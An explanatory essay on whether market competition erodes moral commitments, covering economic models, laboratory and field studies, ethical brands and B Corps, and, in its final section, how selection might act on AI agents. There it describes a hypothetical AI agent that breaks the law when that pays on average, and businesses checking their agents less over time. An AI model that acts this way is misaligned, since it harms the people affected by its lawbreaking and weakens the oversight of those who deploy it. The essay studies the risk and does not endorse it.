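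The other exception is suppliers who cannot run at a loss. In the last row of the shoe table, the owner would like to hire adults and sell below cost. If the bank won't allow that, the owner has to charge at least $10 and can sell only 500 pairs, which brings no profit but moral satisfaction the owner values at $1,500. Hiring children is worth $1,563 to the owner, so the owner hires children.

Non-profit hospitals and schools are in a similar position because they also have to cover their costs. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when buyers like laxity and competition becomes very intense, every supplier ends up behaving like the least ethical profit-making firm in the market. A market made up only of non-profits can behave well, but a single profit-making entrant is enough to change that. They would therefore shield non-profits from such rivals rather than weaken competition in general. Workers'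 and investors' scruples survive in the model because people who accept lower pay or returns from an ethical firm reduce its costs.

Some kinds of misconduct may be more common in competitive markets, and others in concentrated ones. In Britain, thousands of firms mis-sold payment protection insurance, which covers loan repayments, but fewer than twenty banks took part in setting LIBOR, the interest rate benchmark that some of them rigged. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2021) presents a model that allows for both patterns. In the model, the penalty for firms that regulators catch depends partly on their profits. If new rivals force prices down, the expected penalty shrinks faster than the temptation to misbehave, and misconduct increases. If firms respond to new rivals by charging their most loyal customers more, misconduct decreases.

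Thanassoulis also considers acts that people find revolting in themselves. He treats the revulsion as a fixed cost, and a small firm in a crowded market earns too little from misconduct to make up for it. Firms in a market with many small competitors therefore behave well. Thanassoulis is guessing about which kinds of financial misconduct revolt people in this way.

### Mice, leprosy operations and vaccines

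The best-known experiment on markets and morals used laboratory mice. Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran it in Bonn in 2012 and published it in *Science* the next year. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would normally have killed them. The researchers bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

In one experiment, some participants chose alone between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Others traded as buyers and sellers. If a seller with a mouse and a buyer agreed on how to split €20, the mouse was killed. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people deciding alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less, compared with 72% of sellers in pairs of one buyer and one seller, and 76% of sellers in a market of seven buyers and nine sellers. The price in the larger market was about €5, according to Legal Planet's *On our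 reading list* (2013).

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. In a university press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk explained that traders can excuse themselves by thinking that somebody else will make the deal if they don't. Falk and Szech also tested a good with no moral significance, and people valued it about the same whether they decided alone or traded.

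Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that the wrong group is called the "market". Shoppers rarely haggle in pairs and usually decide alone whether to pay a fixed price, like the people offered €10. Breyer and Weimann also point out that about the same share of mice died in both settings, 45.9% when people decided alone and 47.7% in pairs.

Falk and Szech replied that far fewer mice should have died in pairs, because if 45.9% of people would accept €10, both members of a pair would do so only 21% of the time. Breyer and Weimann answer that a pair can also trade if one person wants €5 and the other €15. Every deal needs at least one person who will take €10 or less, and about 71% of pairs would include one. So if people had kept the same values when they traded, anything between 21% and 71% of the mice could have died. The observed 47.7% is near the middle of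 that range, so the number of deaths does not show whether trading changed people's values.

A more damaging objection is that people deciding alone chose once, while traders played ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied trading and repetition separately. Their participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs or let the researchers give 60 francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. The table gives the proportion who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

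| | Deciding alone | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

The gap between the top-left and bottom-right figures is almost exactly the one Falk and Szech found, but nearly all of it comes from the number of rounds. Part of that effect comes from how willingness was measured. Bartling and colleagues, following Falk and Szech, used each person's lowest price over ten rounds, so somebody who wavered once counted as willing. When they used each person's middle price instead, the ten-round figures were 57.1% alone and 56.6% trading, still well above the one-round figures. They suggest that people who behave well in one round may feel free to behave badly in another.

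Falk and Szech had also interpreted the falling prices in their larger market as a sign of moral decay. Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, ran similar markets with and without harm to others, in this case a cancelled donation of measles vaccine. With six sellers and four buyers, prices fell in both versions because the sellers were competing for scarce buyers, so prices are weak evidence about morals.

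Scruples reduced trading in a market with five buyers and five sellers. Participants made 98% of the possible deals when no vaccine donation was at stake and 67% when one was. With six buyers and four sellers, they made 93% of the possible deals even when a donation was at stake. When a buyer in that market refused a deal, another buyer usually took it, so refusing did not save the donation.

*Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) comes closest to testing selection in a laboratory. In earlier experiments each person could make only one deal per round, so the least scrupulous could not take over the trade of those who refused. Here, each market had five buyers and five sellers, and each deal cancelled a vaccine donation costing about €1.50. A trader could make one deal per round in one version, three in another, and in a third could supply the whole market alone.

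In the third version, people traded as much as they would have if they cared nothing about the vaccines. About 83% tried to make deals that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16% when each person could make only one deal. People rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three versions, so they still believed it was wrong.

A few unscrupulous traders might have taken over the market, or most people might have decided that refusing was pointless. To test these explanations, Ziegler and colleagues put together markets of people whose concern for the vaccines was close to average and told them so. Without unusually ruthless traders, selection could have little effect, but conduct was just as bad. The researchers conclude that the excuse "someone else will do it" explains the result and selection does not. In another test, traders who thought others could more easily replace them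 also traded more. Scrupulous traders adapted within a few rounds.

This study also found some erosion in markets with one deal per person, even though people deciding alone repeated their choices as often as the traders did. This result conflicts with that of Bartling and colleagues, and nobody has explained the difference.

### Forty-five experiments at once

Such disagreements arise partly because each team designs its own experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs at the same time, randomly assigning 18,123 participants to a design and then to either competition or a comparison group.

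In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and those in competition earned a bonus for reporting a higher score than a rival. In another, people competed at a task for a £10 prize and then chose how much of 50p to give to charity. In a third, good performers received symbolic medals, and players could then raise or lower one another's money.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an effect of −0.085 on a scale where 0.2 is considered small. If one person were picked at random from the competition group and one from the comparison group, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. Leaving out four designs with unusually many dropouts in one group reduced the effect to about −0.063. In the half of the designs that the teams themselves rated highest, the average effect was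 not statistically significant.

The true effect varied widely between designs, by about 1.6 times the typical margin of chance error in a single design. Huber and colleagues estimate that a team running one such experiment could easily have found anything from a fairly strong harmful effect to a moderate beneficial one. Falk and Szech's result and its opposite would both fit that pattern, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one experiment.

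The average may not apply well to business. In 19 of the 45 designs, behaving badly did not help anyone win, so those designs tested whether competition puts people in a worse frame of mind. In Shleifer's argument, by contrast, owners behave badly because scruples lose them sales. The 26 designs in which bad conduct did help produced no clearly different result, but the study had limited power to detect a difference. Participants also competed online with strangers for small sums, and their livelihoods were not at risk.

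### Emissions tests, taxes and nursing homes

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits, and drivers whose cars fail have to pay for repairs. In a 2013 study of 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages, Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which suggests that drivers were shopping for a lenient garage.

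This is Dewatripont and Tirole's fixed-price case in practice. Rules limited what garages could charge, customers wanted leniency, and other people breathed the exhaust. Bennett and colleagues also found that newly opened garages used leniency to win customers from established ones. New entry can therefore make lenient garages more common even if no existing garage lowers its standards.

In 2009 Hongbin Cai and Qiao Liu published a study of tax avoidance by Chinese industrial firms, which tests a claim close to Shleifer's claim about bribes that reduce taxes. They compared firms' reported profits with the profits implied by their sales and costs. Firms in more competitive industries hid more profit, and so did firms at a disadvantage within their industry. Shleifer's argument would suggest the second result, since disadvantaged firms were least able to bear the extra tax that came with honest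 reporting. Neither this study nor the garage study can show whether businesses that refused to cheat closed more often.

Hospitals provide some evidence on non-profits. Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study by Richard Arnould, Marianne Bertrand and Kevin Hallock, who found that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from for-profit ones tied managers' pay and dismissals more closely to financial results. Donors noticed and gave less, leaving the hospitals with less donated money for their mission.

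Dewatripont and Tirole also cite a 2021 study of American nursing homes by Atul Gupta and colleagues. After private equity firms bought homes, short-term deaths among patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, rose 10%, an estimated 20,150 lives lost over twelve years. Nursing staff declined, while spending on interest, rent and monitoring fees rose. These purchases resemble the takeovers that Hart and Zingales worry about, because conduct changed when control did. But the study does not show that the buyers had an advantage over owners who spent more on nurses, or that competition caused the sales.

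### What a test of selection would need

Comparing pass rates across cities cannot show whether competition made existing garages more lenient or replaced strict garages with lenient ones. Suppose 40 of a city's 100 garages are strict, new rivals open, and ten years later only 28 of 100 are strict. Twelve strict garages may have become lenient, which is adaptation, or twelve may have closed and been replaced by lenient newcomers, which is selection. The city's pass rate could rise by the same amount in both cases.

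To tell them apart, a researcher would have to measure each firm's conduct before competition increased, then follow every firm until it closed, changed hands, changed its conduct or reached the end of the study. The increase would have to come from something unrelated to the firms' conduct, such as a change in licensing rules that affected only some cities. Otherwise, lenient garages might have opened where drivers already wanted leniency. The study would also need to record each firm's size, because a strict garage could survive but lose half its customers.

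A study of whether competition drives out strict garages would need to separate the effects of scruples from those of poor management, a problem that also affects the studies of prejudiced employers. One check would be to compare strict garages with lenient ones that had similar costs and finances before the new rivals arrived. The study would also have to run for decades, because a small gap in growth rates changes market shares very slowly.

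An experiment could speed up this selection by letting earnings carry over, so that traders who made little in one round could make fewer deals in the next, and those who lost everything had to leave. In Ziegler and colleagues' markets, traders' earnings did not affect how much they could trade later. Participants who refused to cancel donations therefore lost money but stayed in the market, which a firm that keeps losing money cannot do.

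## 2000 to 2026: what happened to ethical brands

A company that spends money on its principles can go bankrupt or be bought. Larger companies bought Ben & Jerry's, The Body Shop and Cadbury, three consumer brands with a reputation for ethics, and people who think competition destroys principled firms often cite these cases. A sale alone doesn't show what happened to the ethics, so it helps to ask whether each firm survived as an independent business, whether its brand survived, and whether anyone kept the commitment.

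### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and later had it give 7.5% of its pre-tax profit to charity. The multinational Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million. The law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz argued in 2012 that the directors could have refused to sell, though many accounts of the sale say the law obliged them to take the highest bid. Page and Katz pointed out that the founders held shares with extra votes, the company's charitable foundation could veto some takeovers, and Vermont law let directors weigh interests other than those of shareholders.

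As the owner of Ben & Jerry's, Unilever accepted the unusual conditions that the company would keep an independent board and the freedom to pursue its social mission (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Relations broke down in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the local licensee, which kept selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's later sued, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza and Donald Trump and of forcing out a chief executive who supported its activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned.

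In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Greenfield resigned that September, and in December Anuradha Mittal lost her post as chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board. Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive conduct and fostering a toxic culture (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

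In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that the 2000 merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge new rules on who may sit on the board and sue over $4.5 million in payments that they say Unilever missed. The ruling showed that the agreement included protections for the company's mission but gave the people with a reason to enforce them little power to do so.

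The commitment has not disappeared. In September 2026 Ben & Jerry's asked supporters to help keep immigration agents out of schools (*Act Now to Protect Students*, 2026), and in November it urged them to press Congress for trans rights (*Take Action to Support Trans Rights*, 2026). Both causes are risky for an American brand. Three new independent directors with backgrounds in civil rights, free speech and environmental justice joined in August (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*).

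Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen says the brand's owner, Magnum, is destroying its future by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum calls the brand a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). The Ben & Jerry's Foundation said in July that it had lost its funding and might have to stop work, and Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to paying (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). Cohen sees the dispute as being about whether the brand "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026).

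The damage to Ben & Jerry's came from a change of ownership, not from customers. Control passed to owners with other priorities, though the difference didn't matter much for twenty-one years. Annual sales have grown from $237 million in 1999 to roughly €1 billion. Revenue across all the brands of its parent, Magnum, rose more than 12% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by a long summer. Neerman (2026) also reports, in *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, that the founders are trying to separate Ben & Jerry's from Magnum.

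### Cadbury and The Body Shop

The Cadburys were Quakers who built a model village at Bournville, outside Birmingham, for their workers and others. But in 1901 William Cadbury heard that planters on the Portuguese-ruled island of São Tomé, which supplied much of the firm's cocoa, used forced labour. The company kept buying cocoa from the island until 1909, when it stopped together with two other Quaker firms, Fry and Rowntree.

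Cadbury sold shares to the public in 1962, and the family's control faded over the following decades. Kraft, an American food company, made a hostile bid in September 2009 and won in January 2010 at about £11.5 billion. During the bid, hedge funds and other short-term investors raised their holding from about 5% of the shares to about 30%. They bought the shares to sell them to Kraft, which is close to the situation Hart and Zingales describe, where the owners' scruples no longer affect the outcome once a bidder offers enough.

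Kraft had said it would keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory near Bristol open, but within days of winning control of Cadbury it said it would close it. The UK's Takeover Panel publicly criticised Kraft for this. Cadbury itself had decided in 2007 to close Somerdale and move the work to Poland, so Kraft reversed its own plan rather than a Cadbury policy. A clearer change came in 2016, when Mondelez, formerly Kraft's snacks business, replaced the Fairtrade mark that Cadbury had put on Dairy Milk in 2009 with its own cocoa programme. The Fairtrade Foundation remained a partner.

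The Body Shop, which Anita Roddick opened in Brighton in 1976, campaigned against testing cosmetics on animals. L'Oréal bought it in 2006 for £652 million, and Roddick defended the sale as a way to change L'Oréal from inside. In 2017 L'Oréal sold it for about €1 billion to Natura, a Brazilian cosmetics group with strong environmental commitments. Natura bought the struggling Avon business in 2020, ran short of money, and at the end of 2023 sold The Body Shop to the investment firm Aurelius for at most £207 million, about a quarter of what it had paid. The Body Shop's British business went into administration, a form of insolvency, in February 2024. The administrators closed more than 80 of its 198 shops, and the investor group Auréa bought what was left that September.

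The Body Shop opposed animal testing under every owner, and the Vegan Society certified its whole range weeks before the company collapsed. The commitment may have lost commercial value after 2013, when the European Union banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals. Because the ban applied to every seller, it left the shops with less to distinguish them from cheaper rivals. Natura's debts, weak sales and a new owner who found too little cash in the business are more direct explanations for the collapse.

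### Danone and Patagonia

In June 2020, shareholders of Danone, the French yoghurt and bottled water company, voted by more than 99% to make it an *entreprise à mission*, a legal status for companies that write social and environmental goals into their articles of association. The chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. The board removed him in March 2021.

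Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, had campaigned for the change. Danone's share price had dropped by about a quarter in 2020, much further than those of Nestlé and Unilever, and Bluebell complained that Faber had struck the wrong balance between sustainability and returns. In November 2020 he had also angered people on the other side of that debate by announcing up to 2,000 job cuts. Danone kept its mission status after he left. Shareholders had voted almost unanimously for the mission but did not tolerate poor returns for long from the man who championed it, which suggests that many of them had expected the mission to cost little.

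Patagonia, the Californian outdoor clothing company, has never had outside shareholders. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave the voting shares, 2% of the total, to a trust set up to protect the company's purpose. They gave the other 98% to a non-profit, the Holdfast Collective, which receives the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. The company estimated these at about $100 million a year, and by early 2024 the collective had given away more than $71 million. No buyer can take control unless the trust sells its shares. Patagonia could still lose its customers, and four years is too short to judge the arrangement.

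| Company | Independent firm | Brand | Commitment | What did most of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | Sold in 2000 | Much larger than in 2000 | Partly kept, in dispute | Takeover |
| Cadbury | Sold in 2010 | Still a market leader | Weakened | Takeover |
| The Body Shop | Sold in 2006, insolvent in Britain in 2024 | Fewer shops | Kept on animal testing | Management and owners' finances, then lost sales |
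| Danone | Survives | Survives | Legal mission kept, its champion removed | Investors |
| Patagonia | Survives | Survives | Kept | None so far |

No company in the table clearly failed because its principles cost too much. Two of the three that changed hands attracted buyers partly because customers trusted them, so an offset can make a takeover more likely. It can also let the new owner profit from dropping the commitment. Suppose a commitment costs a brand $10 million a year and brings in $12 million of extra profit. A new owner drops it, and each year a quarter of the remaining loyal customers notice and leave. In the first year the owner saves $10 million and loses $3 million. The owner comes out ahead in each of the first six years, gaining about $18 million in total. From the seventh year on, the owner loses more each year than it saves, and after thirty years its net loss is about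 $24 million.

An owner who expects to sell within five years should therefore drop a commitment that a permanent owner should keep. The Body Shop had four owners in the eighteen years after Roddick sold it. None of them abandoned its ban on animal testing, perhaps because customers would have noticed at once. Commitments that customers can't observe, such as those on how suppliers treat their workers, are more likely to be dropped.

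### What shoppers pay for

Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, measured this kind of offset in 26 American supermarkets in 2008 and 2009. The shops sold two Fair Trade coffees, a French roast and a cheaper blend, from self-service bins. For four weeks, half the shops labelled the bins as Fair Trade, while the other half used a label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's name. Then the groups swapped. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

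In another test the shops raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound and told customers that the extra supported Fair Trade. Sales of the French roast, which went from $11.99 to $12.99, did not fall, though the estimate is imprecise and the data fit anything from a 13% drop to an 18% rise. Past promotions suggest that the same price rise without the label would have cut sales by about a third, so even a 13% drop would be much smaller than expected. Sales of the blend, which went from $10.99 to $11.99, fell 30%, and many of its buyers appear to have moved to the one other coffee still at $10.99. Shleifer's remark that people want cheaper shoes fits the blend's customers much better than the French roast's.

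A hypothetical seller that earns $4 on each pound of coffee could, by selling 10% more, recover the cost of a commitment of up to 36 cents a pound. The Fair Trade premium paid to farmers was 20 cents at the time, so the extra sales could cover it without a price rise. A seller with a more expensive commitment would have to raise its price. Like the factory owner in Dewatripont and Tirole's model who cannot sell below cost, it would then need customers like those who bought the French roast.

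The offsetting benefit also goes mostly to the firms that carry the label. In shops with the Fair Trade label, total sales of loose coffee rose only 1.6%, which could be due to chance, and sales of a similar unlabelled French roast fell 9%. Hainmueller and colleagues think part of the labelled coffees' gain was new demand. If some of it came from neighbouring unlabelled coffees, a second or third labelled coffee would have gained less than the first.

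People say in surveys that they will pay far more for ethical goods than they actually do. More than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said in 2006 that they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade. Sales of all Fair Trade goods in the United States came to about $1.4 billion in 2011, less than $5 a person. Broader measures of ethical spending are much larger. The Organic Trade Association, which represents the industry, reported in 2025 that Americans spent $71.6 billion on organic products in 2024, or about $210 each. That was a rise of 5.2%, twice the growth of the market as a whole. But many people buy organic food for their own health, so the figure overstates how much they spend for ethical reasons.

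### Famous cases and ordinary firms

Ben & Jerry's, The Body Shop and Cadbury are famous examples of ethical brands because larger companies bought them, so a list of such cases will make it look as if ethical companies get sold. Ordinary companies are often sold too. A 2015 study of more than 25,000 listed North American companies by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues found that half of any group disappeared within about ten years, far more often through merger or acquisition than through bankruptcy. Ben & Jerry's was listed for about 16 years, The Body Shop for 22 and Cadbury for 48, and Danone is still listed.

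That comparison is biased toward the ethical brands, because a company has to last a while before it becomes famous for anything. Comparing similar companies in the same trade is a little better. Nestlé bought Rowntree, another chocolate maker with Quaker roots, in 1988, but Kraft also bought Terry's of York, which had no Quaker roots, in 1993. The British chains Wilko, Ted Baker and Carpetright collapsed within a year of The Body Shop, and nobody attributed their failures to ethical commitments.

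A proper test has to choose its companies before anyone knows how they turned out. Two recent studies come close to this. They cover two kinds of company with similar names. A B Corporation, or B Corp, is a company that the non-profit B Lab has certified against standards on workers, the environment and governance. It pays a yearly fee and must renew its certificate every three years. A benefit corporation is a company that has adopted the legal form mentioned earlier, which requires no certification.

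*Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025) traced all 7,598 companies that B Lab certified from 2007 to 2022.

| Position at the end of 2022 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still certified | 5,749 | 76% |
| No longer certified, still in business | about 1,290 | 17% |
| No longer certified, closed | about 460 | 6% |
| No longer certified, merged or reorganised | about 90 | 1% |

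For every company that closed, nearly three gave up the certificate and stayed in business. The studies of garages and tax avoidance could not provide this count, which favours adaptation over selection. The count is rough because a company may drop the certificate to save the fee and behave exactly as before, or drop it in its last months and close later. Most of the companies had been certified for only a few years, so there had been little time for them to close or give it up. Steiner and colleagues also had no comparison group of uncertified companies, so they could not tell how many would have closed anyway.

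In *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, Staples and Sharma (2026) compared 99 benefit corporations founded in California in 2012 and 2013 with 138 ordinary corporations picked at random from the same years. In 2025, 18.2% of the benefit corporations and 24.6% of the ordinary ones were still active. Staples and Sharma conclude that a social mission makes no material difference to survival.

The data only weakly support that conclusion. The gap of about 6 points could be due to chance, but the true figure could be anywhere from a 17-point disadvantage for benefit corporations to a 4-point advantage. In the sample, benefit corporations closed at a rate about a fifth higher than the firms they were compared with, about the same gap that Weber and Zulehner found for prejudiced employers in Austria. Staples and Sharma could easily have missed a real gap of that size because they studied only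 237 firms, compared with nearly 30,000 in the Austrian study. Adopting the legal form also costs little, so some of the benefit corporations may never have given up any profit for their mission.

Studies of B Corps' profits and growth have had mixed results. Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes (2026), in *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times*, found that Italian B Corps did better financially than similar uncertified firms during the Covid pandemic. Of the earlier studies they review, several found that B Corps' sales grew faster, others found that growth slowed after certification, and a number found no effect on profitability. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so even the favourable results are weak evidence that the commitments improve financial performance.

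### Foundations as owners

Many Danish companies belong to an industrial foundation, a non-profit body whose main purpose is to preserve the company it owns. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive for more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms.

Much of that gap arises because founders typically set up a foundation about thirty years after starting the company, so firms that failed young never had the chance to join the group. The gap remains large in a fairer comparison of only the firms that reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 30% of the foundation-owned firms and 80% of the others had gone. However, Thomsen and colleagues also count a firm that closes after a merger or sale as gone, and a foundation exists largely to prevent a sale. Founders may also choose a foundation because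 the company is already sound. Foundation-owned and family-owned firms showed no statistically significant difference in how often they closed or sold out.

Foundation-owned firms also borrow less. Equity makes up an average of 42% of assets in otherwise similar firms, and the share is 11 percentage points higher in foundation-owned ones. Nobody can press a foundation for dividends, so profits stay in the business as a reserve. These firms also live longer, which fits Dutta and Radner's point about reserves.

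The American chocolate company Hershey is a natural comparison with Cadbury. A charitable trust that funds a school for poor children controls most of Hershey's votes. Mondelez, which owns Cadbury, offered about $23 billion for Hershey in 2016, and Hershey turned it down. But the trust had put the company up for sale in 2002, and backed out only after protests from the town and a lawsuit by Pennsylvania's attorney general. Foundation ownership leaves the decision to sell with a few trustees, and they can change their minds.

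Foundation ownership protects only the commitments that the founder wrote down. Most Danish charters commit the foundation to the company's survival, which is not in itself a moral commitment, and a foundation might well decide that the company will last longer if it drops a costly principle. Patagonia's trust is a rarer design because its purpose is to protect the company's values as well as its independence. American law discourages the Danish model by heavily taxing private foundations that hold more than 20% of a business. Patagonia's other owner, the Holdfast Collective, avoids that rule because it is a different type of non-profit, whose donors get no tax deduction. Several AI companies have since tried their own ownership structures with similar aims.

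## The argument extended to AI, 1998 to 2026

Firms and states change slowly, partly because the people who run them take years to train or replace. Since the late 1990s a few economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what competition would do to moral commitments if the competitors could spread for millions of years, or copy themselves in seconds. Their evidence is almost entirely models and thought experiments, which can show what follows from an assumption but not how often the assumption is true.

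### From star colonists to AI agents

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked how colonists would behave as they spread from star to star. Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star system, so whoever lands first keeps it, and that colonists differ in what they value. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", small ships that found new colonies. In a simplified form, the number of descendants a colony can expect is

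*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the colony's resources, *C* is the cost of one seed and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If a colony can produce 1,000 seeds and one in 100 survives, it will have ten descendants, more than it needs to replace itself. Some of those descendants can therefore launch earlier or fly faster, lose more seeds on the way and still replace themselves. They reach the next stars first. Their own descendants can do the same, until each colony leaves only one survivor on average and none can go faster without dying out.

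In Hanson's model, colonists at the front put everything into speed, whatever their ancestors valued. A colony that spent a tenth of its resources on music would launch a tenth fewer seeds and fall behind. Hanson compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves ash. He built the model partly to explain why astronomers see so many unused stars and no aliens. Any colonists behind the front would hurry after it instead of building things we could see.

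The result depends on selection acting over many generations. According to *Space races*, a later paper on the same problem, Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection many rounds, whereas long-range settlement takes few. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very fast AI progress might bring, estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are within reach, and that accelerating a one-kilogram probe for each of them to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. If one civilisation can launch all its probes directly, competition among its descendants has little time to change their aims. In Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

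Hanson wrote about colonists who compete to be fast. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, considered what competition might do to the competitors' minds. He described futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He thought that in some conditions only a worldwide policy to change what evolution rewards could prevent this.

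In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith illustrated the same worry with an analogy to holidays. A very demanding employer gives staff only as much time off as keeps them productive. Under intense competition, consciousness, pleasure and beauty might likewise survive only as far as they help with the work.

The blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" discusses the problem. According to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, the essay's worry about AI is that AI systems can multiply until they have used up all available resources. Only those that put everything into growth would then survive, so any values their makers gave them would disappear. Carlsmith complains that the essay does not clearly separate collective action problems from inherent disadvantage.

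The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the argument to AI companies and their products in 2023. Natural selection can happen without genes, as long as competitors vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions. Businesses will give their AI agents different goals and limits. One may tell its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one may tell them not to get caught breaking it.

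Suppose two AI agents each do 1,000 jobs a year and earn $100 on each. The strict agent always obeys the law, and the loose agent breaks it when that is profitable on average. In 20 of the jobs, an agent could make another $400 by breaking the law, with a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine. The strict agent earns $100,000. The loose agent makes an average of $200 more on each of the 20 jobs and earns $104,000. If the fine were $5,000, breaking the law would lose money on average, so the loose agent would obey the law and earn the same as the strict one. The loose agent never does worse on average, because it can always act as the strict one does. This assumes that nobody treats the loose agent differently for being willing to break the law.

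Hendrycks expects both selection and adaptation to follow. Businesses that use the more profitable agents will grow, and the others will copy them. Businesses will also check their agents less and less, because checking costs money and a rival may have stopped. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that competition will select for the least conscientious companies and countries and that the rest will race to the bottom.

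### Why AI might speed up selection

Selection depends on the number of generations, not years. A human generation takes decades, while a company can replace an AI system within months. Hendrycks thinks a generation might last minutes if AI systems come to design their own successors.

AI is also easier to copy than a business. A successful drugstore chain has to build shops and train staff to expand, but the owner of a successful AI system can run a thousand more copies as soon as the chips are available. Businesses can also adapt one system to many tasks, with different limits on each, which creates more variants for competitive selection to act on.

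AI may also leave competitors with less slack, the surplus that lets an actor do something other than compete. Nike's brand gives it slack, and so does a Danish foundation's reserve. If owners keep adding copies of an AI system until each one earns only its running costs, no surplus is left to pay for moral commitments.

The two groups of firms that grew 5% and 4% a year show how much speed matters. Suppose they grow by those percentages ten times a year instead of once. The table gives the scrupulous group's share of the total, starting from half.

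| Years | One round a year | Ten rounds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 38% |
| 10 | 48% | 28% |
| 20 | 45% | 13% |
| 50 | 38% | 0.8% |

With ten rounds a year, the scrupulous group falls to an eighth of the market within twenty years. Offsets help only if they are nearly complete. If they cover half the cost of the scruple, the group still falls to 8% of the market after 50 years, and if they cover three-quarters, it falls to 23%.

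The example makes the large assumption that faster rounds bring faster growth. At 5% growth ten times a year, the unscrupulous firms would grow 63% a year and reach 39 billion times their original size after 50 years. If AI only divided the same yearly growth into ten smaller steps, of 0.5% for the unscrupulous firms and 0.4% for the scrupulous ones, the scrupulous group would keep its 38% share. But its share would also fall to 0.8% in a market of fixed size if the unscrupulous group gained about 1% on it in each round, for example because customers switched from one AI agent to another every few weeks.

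Easy copying can also protect a commitment, because a computer can check an AI's files against duplicates and correct the errors, whereas animals' genes mutate and a firm's staff retire. A business that wanted an honest AI agent could in principle run the same one for decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about dictators, who could keep replacing their AI officials with fresh copies of one loyal version. Copying makes each type of AI more stable, but it also lets the more profitable type replace the others sooner.

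### Compete now, spend later

The main reply to this argument is that actors with good values can copy any rival's way of gaining power until the competition is over, and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. The AI researcher Paul Christiano named this the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith illustrates it with a person who wants to create happiness and a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both need resources first, so both can gather them in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally make.

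The investor who gave a fifth of their income to the poor could use this strategy. If they give every year, their $100 grows at 4% a year to $711 after 50 years, and they have given away $153. If they instead reinvested everything at 5%, they would have $1,147, as much as the rival who cares only about growth, and could then give it all away, but people who were poor during those 50 years would get nothing.

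The strategy should work well for Hanson's colonists too. A ship that can found a colony must carry an enormous amount of information, and an instruction to build good lives after the expansion ends would add almost nothing to its weight.

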